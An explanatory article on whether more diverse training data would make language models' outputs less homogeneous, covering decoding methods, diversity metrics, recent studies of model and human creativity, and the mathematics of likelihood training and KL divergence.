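# Whether more diverse training data would make language models' outputs less alike

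## What does it mean for a model's answers to be homogeneous?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting how a passage continues. Several groups of researchers have found that these assistants tend to give similar answers to requests that have many good answers, which they call homogeneity. Some propose training models on the most diverse data available. This may not help, because text generation favours high-probability continuations, so models may still give the most common answer however diverse the data is.

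The standard example of homogeneous answers comes from asking models for a metaphor about time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for one, 50 times each, and the answers most often compared time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The river dominated again, but there were also many rarer comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The river could be so common because of the text the models learned from, the way they learned, or the way a system turns their predictions into an answer.

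### From a body of text to an assistant

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four candidates, in which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system selects one token, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from all the text before that token.

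These probabilities come from training, which has three stages. The first, pretraining, uses a corpus, the body of text that the model's developers have gathered, mostly from the web. At each position in the corpus, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. For the model above, the penalty is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the average penalty, which is the same as making the corpus as probable as possible under the model. This is why it is called the likelihood objective (textbooks also call it cross-entropy loss). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to answer requests.

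Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the pretraining objective but uses prompts paired with suitable responses as data. Preference optimisation follows. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable and the rejected kind less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these preferences and then scores the assistant's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a reward model. Pretraining and SFT fit the model to what people wrote, whereas both preference methods use labels that record only which of two answers somebody liked more.

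### From probabilities to an answer

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate rule, the decoding method, uses those probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin describe its output as generic and often repetitive, and say that practitioners do not use it with large models.

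Greedy decoding can even miss the mode, the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model completes "Time is" in only three ways: "a river" with probability 0.40, "the tide" with 0.35 and "the wind" with 0.25. The first word is "the" with probability 0.60 and "a" with 0.40, so greedy decoding picks "the" and produces "the tide", although "a river" is more probable.

Ancestral sampling draws each token at random with exactly the probability the model gives it. Karan and Du (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this also draws whole answers with exactly the probabilities the model assigns to them. In the example, "a river" would appear in 40% of answers over the long run. The most likely answer comes up most often, but no more often than its probability implies.

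Deployed systems usually don't use pure ancestral sampling, for a reason that goes back to much weaker models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 and found that searching for the most probable continuation produced endless loops, while pure sampling produced gibberish. They blamed the gibberish on the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together come up often enough to derail a passage. According to *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022), the tail is unavoidable because the function that turns scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

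Holtzman and colleagues' solution was nucleus sampling, or top-p. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales what remains to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, the textbook example keeps "all", "the" and "your", which together hold 0.92, and drops "that". The three survivors then have probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. (An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens, whatever the shape of the distribution.)

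The other common setting is temperature, T. For a single choice among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it replaces each probability by

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

so each probability goes to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution: in the textbook example, T = 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and T = 0.1 lifts it to 0.95. Temperatures above 1 flatten it, and at T = 10 the four words are nearly level, between 0.23 and 0.27.

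Real systems apply temperature one token at a time, and Karan and Du show that this gives different results from applying the same formula to whole answers. Take the three completions again, at T = 0.5. Squaring the probabilities of the whole answers and rescaling would raise "a river" from 0.40 to 0.46. But at the first token, "a" has a probability of 0.40 and "the" has 0.60, and squaring widens that gap. As a result, "a river" falls to 0.31 and "the tide" rises to 0.46. Lower temperatures do tend to concentrate the output, but not necessarily on the answer that was most probable to begin with.

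### Two things "diverse data" can mean

Training data can be diverse in two largely unrelated ways. It has corpus breadth if it spans many topics, sources, languages and styles, as would an encyclopedia that covered every subject in a hundred languages but treated each question only once. It has conditional diversity if the answers to the same prompt vary a lot, as they would in a collection of ten thousand schoolchildren's responses to a single essay prompt. Someone who calls for more diverse training data could mean either, and widening a corpus may or may not add to the number of different answers it holds for a given prompt.

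*From Macro to Micro* (2025) notes that earlier work on diversity in supervised fine-tuning data concentrated on the instructions, for example by choosing them from as many topic clusters as possible, and sets out to vary the responses as well. In *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026), a developer must divide a budget between paying for more prompts and paying for more responses to each prompt. The best number of responses per prompt depends on how much responses vary within a prompt compared with across prompts, and on how much a prompt costs compared with a response.

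The same ambiguity affects measurements of output. A model that answers a thousand different questions will produce varied text even if it would answer each question identically every time. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) separates the variety due to the prompts from the variety the model adds. In one test, the score rose faster when the prompts left the type of animal open than when they specified it, as it should. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts studies of post-training partly by whether they compare answers to one input or answers across inputs. The time metaphor concerns only variety among answers to a single prompt.

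### Putting a number on variety

Suppose a model answers the time prompt with a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%. Two independent answers are both rivers with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, both thieves with probability 0.09 and both weavers with probability 0.01. The sum, 0.46, is the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Its inverse, about 2.2, is the effective number of answers. The model gives three different answers, but it repeats itself as often as if it chose evenly among 2.2. If K answers are equally likely, the effective number is K.

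A high collision probability doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, since perhaps 60% of human writers would also say river. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) therefore divides the model's collision probability by that of the target, the population whose answers the model should reproduce. A collision ratio of 1 means the right amount of variety, and a ratio of 2 means half as many effective choices as the target offers. The paper uses the term mode collapse only for ratios above 1 and calls ratios below 1 over-dispersion. If the target is the 60/30/10 split, a model that matches it has a ratio of 1. If the model chose among the three answers in a single step at T = 0.5, the split would become about 78/20/2 and the ratio would be 1.4. A ratio of 1 still doesn't guarantee a match, since a model that answered thief 60% of the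 time and river 30% would have the same ratio.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models. Models can repeat themselves without being similar, as when one always answers "river" and another always answers "thief". But two models can agree often only if at least one of them repeats itself at least as often. The chance that their answers match is the sum, over all answers, of the product of the two models' probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the square root of the product of their collision probabilities (for each model, the chance that two of its own answers match). Two models that each have an effective 20 answers will therefore agree at most 5% of the time.

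Some papers, including one by Schaeffer and colleagues, use a second effective number, based on entropy, which gives more weight to rare answers. For the 60/30/10 split it is about 2.5, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

All this requires a way to decide when two answers are the same. Two paragraphs will almost never match word for word, even if both compare time to a river. One option is to label each answer by its main idea and count the labels. Another is to replace the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity between 0 and 1. To measure embedding similarity, for example, a model converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is how closely their lists point in the same direction. The Vendi score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng in *The Vendi Score* (2022), combines all the pairwise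 similarities in a sample into an effective number of dissimilar items. It runs from 1, when all n items are identical, to n, when all are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). If every pair is either identical or completely dissimilar, the Vendi score equals the entropy-based effective number.

Embedding similarity is convenient, and it is the main measure in *Artificial Hivemind*, but a high score doesn't always mean that two answers express the same idea. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that half scored above roughly 0.7 and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Such answers still share a topic, a format and often a tone, which also affect the score. A score of 0.8 can therefore be mistaken for near-duplication when compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for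 answers to unrelated prompts.

### Which kind of variety a prompt calls for

Users don't want five different answers to a question about who won a prize. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain et al., 2025) starts from that observation and sorts prompts into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. The test is whether a user who had seen one answer would find a second one redundant.

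| Kind of task | Example | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Who won a given award | None wanted |
| Several correct answers, one requested | Name a Harry Potter book | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Pick a number from 1 to 100 | Another number |
| Problem with one solution | Solve 2⁸ = 4ˣ | Another method |
| Problem with many solutions | Tighten a door knob without a screwdriver | Another solution or method |
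| Encyclopedic question | Have any major countries restored the death penalty? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A four-line love poem, or a story | Plot, setting, tone, genre or point of view |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a name for a son | Another viewpoint |

By this standard, two river metaphors in different words are probably one answer, and a measure that counts shared vocabulary would miss the repetition. Two solutions that both reach 4 may be two answers if one rewrites both sides of the equation as powers of 2 and the other takes logarithms. Jain and colleagues checked the scheme with only 22 annotators, who judged 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. General-purpose measures matched the human judgements less closely than language models given the category's definition did. Embedding similarity did better on open-ended prompts than on others, which gives some support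 for using it on metaphors.

Sameness can also be good or bad within a single kind of output. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran found that models' outputs were less varied than their training data in both code and book reviews. The narrowing favoured efficient programs in the code, but it made the reviews of books that had divided readers all positive. Increasing variety for every kind of question can also introduce errors. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked for different responses on questions with one correct answer, they got about two distinct answers in every five responses, and at least one of the two had to be wrong.

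## How alike are the answers of current models?

The time metaphors were a small part of *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, as The Hechinger Report noted. To test models on requests that people really make, Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short requests in English from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified 26,070 of these as open-ended, meaning that they allowed more than one good answer. The researchers named this set Infinity-Chat. About 58% of the requests ask for creative content, 24% for an explanation of a concept and 15% for ideas, and some fall into more than one category.

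The experiments used 100 of these requests, after people had confirmed that they were open-ended. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of them, the largest or strongest from each family. The temperature was 1 and nucleus sampling used a p of 0.9, which left plenty of room for variety.

Jiang and colleagues measured within-model repetition by taking a model's 50 answers to one request and averaging the embedding similarity of all the pairs. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in 44%. When they used a temperature of 2 with min-p, a decoding method that adjusts its probability cut-off to the model's confidence, 61% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. They concluded that any remedy must include changes to training, but Schaeffer and colleagues later increased the measured variety just by rewording the prompt.

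Answers from different models were nearly as similar. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81. When asked for a short description of some iPhone cases, both wrote "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so they probably share much of their training.

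To see how far the models' answers mix, the researchers pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, these came from about 8 models. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that they would come from about 22 models if an answer carried no trace of the model that wrote it. So different models often give very similar answers, but the models are far from interchangeable.

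Jiang and colleagues say the exact causes of the similarity between models are unclear because companies keep the details of training private. They mention shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible explanations. They tested only models that had been trained to follow instructions, so their results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

### One dominant metaphor, and a threshold that is too easy to pass

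The original paper described the time metaphors as forming "just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver, based on a plot that reduced each answer's embedding to two coordinates. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, on time and eleven other topics. They found that two coordinates keep only 25% to 41% of the variation among answers, so such a plot can make quite different answers look like one group.

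Schaeffer and colleagues then used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, instead of embeddings to identify what each of the 750 answers about time compared it to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Other images were rarer. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors.) Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues' own data. The river appeared in 90.2% of those, the thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues have since softened the caption of their picture, which now refers to "two visually prominent regions".

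The long tail is weaker evidence of variety than it seems, because much of it comes from 132 answers that list several metaphors and leave the choice to the user. These answers are concentrated in 5 of the 15 models. Among the 617 answers that give only one metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1%, so two answers drawn at random from that group would both be rivers 72% of the time. The entropy-based effective number is 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters, as in the original description, would give. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but they object that the models' default output does contain alternatives, which matters for anyone who hopes to bring them out without retraining.

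Time is also an unusually uniform topic. The researchers chose twelve topics, including love, food and the internet, before collecting any data, and each model's metaphors were most alike when the topic was time. Averaged over the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, which is still a lot of repetition but much less than the river example suggests.

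A more general problem is that pairs of answers with different ideas can pass the threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their revised paper that their comparison with answers to unrelated prompts only gives a sense of scale and is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues use a stricter baseline, the share of pairs with different ideas that still pass the threshold. That share was 20% when Claude separated the ideas by reading the text and 32% when a clustering algorithm did.

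The 61% that Jiang and colleagues found under min-p is two to three times those figures, so the shared prompt doesn't explain everything. If 20% to 32% of different-idea pairs pass the threshold, at least 43% to 52% of all pairs must express the same idea for the total to reach 61%. That would mean a collision probability of around one half, or about two effective answers per request. This estimate is rough because the 61% refers to pairs from the same model, whereas the different-idea pairs come from many models. If answers from one model share a style that raises their similarity, the true amount of repetition is lower.

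### Do people repeat one another as much?

Neither study compared the models with people. The river has been a common metaphor for time since Heraclitus, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, so a model that mentions it constantly might be reproducing human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but dropped the results because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

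Wenger and Kenett compared models with humans on standard psychological tests of creativity in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), which *PNAS Nexus* published as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). They recruited 114 people through the survey platform Prolific and excluded 12 who had answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. They tested 22 models, but the main statistics use only seven, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity.

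Each participant took three tests. In the first, they listed creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In the second, Forward Flow, they started from a given word and wrote the next word that came to mind, then the next, up to 20 times. In the third, they listed ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. Wenger and Kenett turned each participant's full response into an embedding and measured the distance between participants' embeddings as 1 minus their similarity. A larger distance means more varied responses.

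| Test | Mean distance between models | Mean distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative uses of an object | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Individually, the models were about as original as people, scoring slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. A user who sees only one answer would have no reason to suspect that other models would give a similar one.

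Part of the gap on the first test arises because models tend to write longer phrases than people do, and to write them in the same way. Wenger and Kenett tried three versions of the instructions to make the lengths match, then compared only the one-word answers. Among these, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The effect size was 1.1, which is half the original effect but still large. They also compared their volunteers' answers with answers that other researchers had collected in person before chat assistants became common. The variety was roughly the same, so it is unlikely that many volunteers had secretly used a model.

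This is strong evidence that the models of 2024 were more alike than people are, at least on short creative tasks. People are a reasonable standard of comparison, since two models that reproduced the variety of human writing should give answers about as different as two people's. But embedding distances can't be converted into a collision ratio, so we can't use the result to work out how many times fewer ideas the models have. The result also doesn't show how much any one model repeats itself. On that question, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* reports that when GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, took the ten-word test repeatedly, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of its lists.

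### Are models growing more alike?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models' answers are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each of the 100 Infinity-Chat requests once and listed creative uses for ten objects. The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods and compared models from different developers within each period.

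The distance between models fell on both sets of prompts, from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last for the creative uses, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the Infinity-Chat requests. To check that developers with many models weren't driving the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random per developer and period. The trend was downward every time.

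The downward trend therefore looks solid, but its size depends heavily on the task. On the Infinity-Chat requests, the fitted trend is a drop of about 4% over more than three years. The drop of more than a fifth on creative uses is harder to dismiss, because those prompts ask for original and unexpected ideas. Wenger, one of Patel's co-authors, used the same embedding model in the earlier study, where people scored 0.738. The two studies used different objects and instructions, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that models are moving further from human levels of variety.

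Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, doubted that a single similarity score could show how alike models' answers are, so they used 25 measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. To study how similarity changed over time, they chose one release from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered each of 279 Infinity-Chat requests at least 30 times, so the researchers could measure how much a model repeated itself as well as how similar different models' answers were.

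For answers from the same model, 22 of the 25 measures changed significantly over the two years, 17 of them toward greater similarity. For answers from different models, 21 changed significantly, 14 of them toward greater difference. Qiu and colleagues conclude that each model's own answers have become more alike, but that answers from different models have not.

Models can repeat themselves more while matching each other less, as a small invented example shows. Suppose two models both answer the time prompt with a river half of the time and a thief the other half. Two answers then match 50% of the time, whether they come from the same model or from different ones. Now suppose that a newer version of the first model says river 90% of the time, and a newer version of the second says thief 90% of the time. Two answers from the same model now match 82% of the time, but answers from different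 models match only 18% of the time. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model and prompt, so their data can't show whether models have come to repeat themselves more.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models had fallen, by 10%, so the two studies are consistent on the measure they share. Their disagreement comes from the other measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
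|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | General meaning of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| InfoMatch | Content, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | Overlap in wording | +3.2% |
| BLEU | Overlap in wording, counted in short phrases | +1.2% |
| List use | Whether the answer contains lists | −39.8% |
| Response length | Number of characters | +31.5% |
| Lexical diversity | Richness of vocabulary | +78.0% |
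| Closing template | How the answer ends | +169.0% |

The first two rows both concern meaning, but they move in opposite directions. Suppose someone asks two models how to sleep better. One recommends a fixed bedtime and less coffee, and the other a cooler room and no screens. Embeddings of the whole answers mostly reflect that both are lists of sleep tips, so the similarity is high. Sentence-by-sentence matching compares the individual tips, which differ, so the similarity is low. If models converge on the same general kind of answer but include different details, the first distance falls and the second rises.

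Qiu and colleagues tested which measure is closer to what readers notice by having eight annotators rate 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. The annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.42 with the whole-answer embedding and 0.61 with InfoMatch. Both measures use the same embedding model, so the difference comes from InfoMatch comparing sentences instead of whole answers. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the annotators rated its overall similarity only 2 out of 5. With 90 pairs, the gap between the two correlations could partly be chance, but it fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that answers with quite different ideas often score above 0.7.

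The tally of 14 measures out of 21 also needs some care, because it gives as much weight to an answer's closing phrase as to its content, and someone who wants fresh ideas won't care much whether two models sign off differently. On content, one measure fell by a tenth, one rose by a tenth and the two based on wording rose slightly. The difference in length could explain part of the rise in InfoMatch, since the gap between models grew by almost a third and a long answer contains more sentences that a short one can't match. So models seem to have converged on the same general kinds of answers, but there is no good evidence that their specific points have converged.

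The choice of models may matter as well. Patel and colleagues covered commercial and open-weight models, starting in early 2023. Qiu and colleagues found their trend in five open-weight families over a shorter period, and the models' sizes varied between releases. They also added three commercial models, all lightweight versions, to a comparison of 18 current models. In that comparison, the mean embedding distance was 0.101 between two answers from the same model and 0.176 between answers from different models. The models differed much more in wording, especially in how they opened and closed their answers.

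Repetition within a single model is the less disputed half of the trend, and it appears in all five groups of measures used by Qiu and colleagues. Users also see this repetition when they ask one assistant for another suggestion.

### Variety in factual claims

A third study points towards growing variety, but it uses a different measure. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) examined how many different claims about the world a model makes when asked about a topic. They put each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the fall of the Berlin Wall and K-pop, into the same 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, with and without search results added to the prompt.

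The models produced 1.7 million responses, which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B broke down into 70 million separate claims. A second program grouped claims that implied each other, so that the same fact in different words would count once. The final score is the effective number of distinct claims, calculated from entropy. Larger samples contain more rare claims, which would make a model look more varied just because it wrote more, so the researchers first cut the samples down to the same estimated level of completeness.

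Variety rose over time in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. GPT-5 had the most varied answers, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic. Wright and colleagues also searched Google for each topic and ran up to 40 of the top pages through the same process, which gave 3,110. Web search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than web search. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reversed the comparison and reported that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the samples from the models.

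These results don't necessarily conflict with Qiu and colleagues'. Wright and colleagues pooled the answers to 200 different prompts about each topic, whereas Qiu and colleagues compared repeated answers to one prompt. A newer model's answers might depend more on a prompt's exact wording, and so include more facts across the 200 prompts, but be almost identical when the same prompt is repeated. Its variety per topic would then rise while its conditional diversity fell.

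The score also counts true and false claims alike. By this measure, small models were more varied than large ones. Medium-sized models averaged about 910 effective claims, small ones about 220 more and large ones about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text, which narrows what they write about a given topic. But small models also tend to make more mistakes, and their false claims may account for some of the difference.

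Adding search results to the prompt had a much bigger effect than size. It raised the score by about 70% on average, and the increase tended to be larger for countries whose topics had more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73). So models can reproduce variety that is in the prompt, but this doesn't show that the same texts would have had the same effect as training data.

Even so, models often leave out much of what they could say. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) tested leading models in two domains where questions have many valid answers, and found that the models kept giving a small set of standard answers.

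The language of the sources also affects what gets left out. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims about national figures and events to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. In five countries, the claims that matched the English articles were significantly more varied than those that matched the local ones, and the reverse was not true in any country. The prompts were in English, so someone who asks an assistant in English about another country's history is more likely to get the version that English-speaking writers tell.

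## Does training on likelihood make a model favour the most common answer?

Several researchers attribute the repetition in models' answers to the training objective. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, write that next-token prediction "favors high-probability continuations, smoothing over outliers". *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that the objective rewards frequent continuations, which makes an innovative style unlikely. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, call generative models "inherently prone" to regression toward the mean.

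The mathematics of likelihood training doesn't support the claim that it makes a model favour the most common answer. A model that fits its data perfectly gives each answer as often as it appears in the data, and a model that fits imperfectly can be too uniform or too varied. The claim matters because, if it is right, more diverse data would achieve little.

### What likelihood training rewards

Suppose that the answers to the time prompt in the training data split 60/30/10 between a river, a thief and a weaver, and treat each answer as a single choice. The average logarithmic penalty then depends on the model's probabilities like this:

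| Model's probabilities (river / thief / weaver) | Average penalty | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.898 | 0 |
| 78 / 20 / 2 | 1.023 | 0.125 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 1.854 | 0.956 |

The model that copies the data's proportions does best. Moving to 78/20/2 reduces the penalty when a river comes up, but the added penalty for thieves and weavers outweighs that gain. The model that is nearly certain of a river does worst, even though it favours the most common answer.

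Training would favour the most common answer if it scored models by counting correct guesses. A model that always guessed "river" would then be right 60% of the time, while one that guessed in proportion to the data would be right only 46% of the time. Training on likelihood instead uses a logarithmic penalty, which statisticians call strictly proper because only the true probabilities give the best average score. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that this is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared.

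The general argument takes one line of algebra. Write p(x) for the share of answer x in the data and q(x) for the model's probability of x. Then

average penalty = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which is 0.898 in the example. The second term is the KL divergence from the data to the model, KL(data‖model), shown in the last column of the table. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model matches the data exactly. Training can't change the entropy, so maximising likelihood is the same as minimising KL(data‖model).

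The same identity holds for text that a model predicts token by token. The total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each position, weighted by how often each context occurs. In a real corpus, a long context rarely occurs twice, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. It learns about the time prompt from many passages in which people compared time to something, in different settings.

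Likelihood training teaches a model to give the most common answer as often as it appears in the data, neither more nor less. If 95% of the writers in the corpus chose a river, a perfectly trained model would also choose a river 95% of the time.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Talk of mode-seeking models usually refers to the opposite divergence, KL(model‖data), which swaps the two distributions:

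KL(data‖model) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

KL(model‖data) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

Suppose a model always answers river. KL(data‖model) is infinite, because the data contain thieves and weavers to which the model gives a probability of zero. KL(model‖data) is only log(1/0.6), or 0.51, because terms with q(x) = 0 drop out of the sum. This second measure does not penalise the model for leaving out the thief and the weaver, but it does penalise it for giving the river more probability than it has in the data. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, therefore overstates slightly when it describes collapse to a single mode under this measure as free of any penalty.

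A standard example shows how the two measures lead to different models. *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024) uses data that consist of numbers in two equally common clusters, one around −3 and one around 3. Each cluster is a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model must be a single bell curve, so it can choose its centre and its width but can't have two peaks. The formulas above give these values for two candidates:

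| Model | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve: centre 0, standard deviation 3 | 2.7 | 179 |
| Narrow curve: centre 3, standard deviation 0.1 | 899 | 0.69 |

Minimising KL(data‖model) leads to mass-covering behaviour. It selects the wide curve because the narrow one gives almost no probability to half of the data. Minimising KL(model‖data) leads to mode-seeking behaviour. It selects the narrow curve (or the identical one at −3) because the wide one puts most of its probability where there are almost no data.

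This example suggests that a likelihood-trained model that can't fit its data will tend to produce things the data don't contain. Only about 10% of the numbers drawn from the wide curve would land in or near either cluster. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) mentions a suggestion that the same effect explains why image generators trained on likelihood produced poor pictures. Aboulalaâ similarly connects mass-covering to hallucination in language models, since a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes produce plausible falsehoods.

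Language models are much more flexible than a single bell curve, and they can easily give high probabilities to several unrelated tokens at once. This matters because the contrast depends on the model being too simple, as *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) notes when it presents the same kind of example. If the model could have two peaks, either measure would lead to a perfect fit. (Reward training with a KL penalty, a common method in post-training, uses the mode-seeking direction, but it adds a reward that changes the optimum as well.)

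The example also shows that a model can simplify without its output drifting towards the average. The wide curve is an extreme simplification, but its variance is exactly that of the data. Similarly, a model that can't distinguish between two people in a group can give each of them the group's whole range of incomes, with the right probabilities, instead of the average. This weakens one of Xie and Xie's main arguments, which is that a model with a finite number of parameters must simplify endlessly varied human life, so its output must drift towards the average.

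When Xie and Xie gave ChatGPT only the age, race and gender of 6,041 people in a long-running American survey and asked it to predict their 2004 incomes, its predictions varied far less than the real incomes. This is weak evidence about the effect of training on likelihood, because best guesses about people's incomes should vary less than the incomes themselves, and ChatGPT had also been through post-training. Xie and Xie say that training approximates the observed distribution, and they attribute part of the lost variation to decoding settings.

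Mass-covering has a weakness that matters for unusual ideas. The penalty for ignoring an answer is infinite only if the model gives it a probability of exactly zero, and it grows slowly as the probability approaches zero. Suppose one answer in 1,000 compares time to a candle. If a model gives that answer a one-in-a-million chance and divides the rest among the other answers in proportion to how common they are, the average penalty rises by only about 0.006. So likelihood training strongly discourages a model from ignoring the second and third most common answers, but gives it only a weak incentive to get any one rare answer right.

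### How far can variety be off?

Skobelev and colleagues used KL divergence to put a limit on errors in variety. If C(p) is the target's collision probability and C(q) is the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The proof treats two independent answers as a single pair. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. One such event is that the two answers match, so the difference between the target's and the model's collision probabilities can't exceed the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs.

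Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2). Since the answers in a pair are independent, the KL divergence between pairs is twice the divergence between single answers. The total variation distance between pairs is therefore at most the square root of KL(p‖q). The argument also works if a similarity score from 0 to 1, such as rescaled embedding similarity, replaces the yes-or-no match.

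In the table of river, thief and weaver models, the 78/20/2 model has a KL divergence of 0.125, so its collision probability can differ from the target's by at most 0.35. The actual difference is 0.19, since the target's collision probability is 0.46 and the model's is 0.65.

The bound means that a likelihood-trained model can't keep favouring the mode much more than the target does as its KL divergence from the target goes to zero. If more data and better training bring the model's probabilities close enough to the target's, its outputs must become about as varied as the target's too. This contradicts the idea that the training objective makes collapse inevitable.

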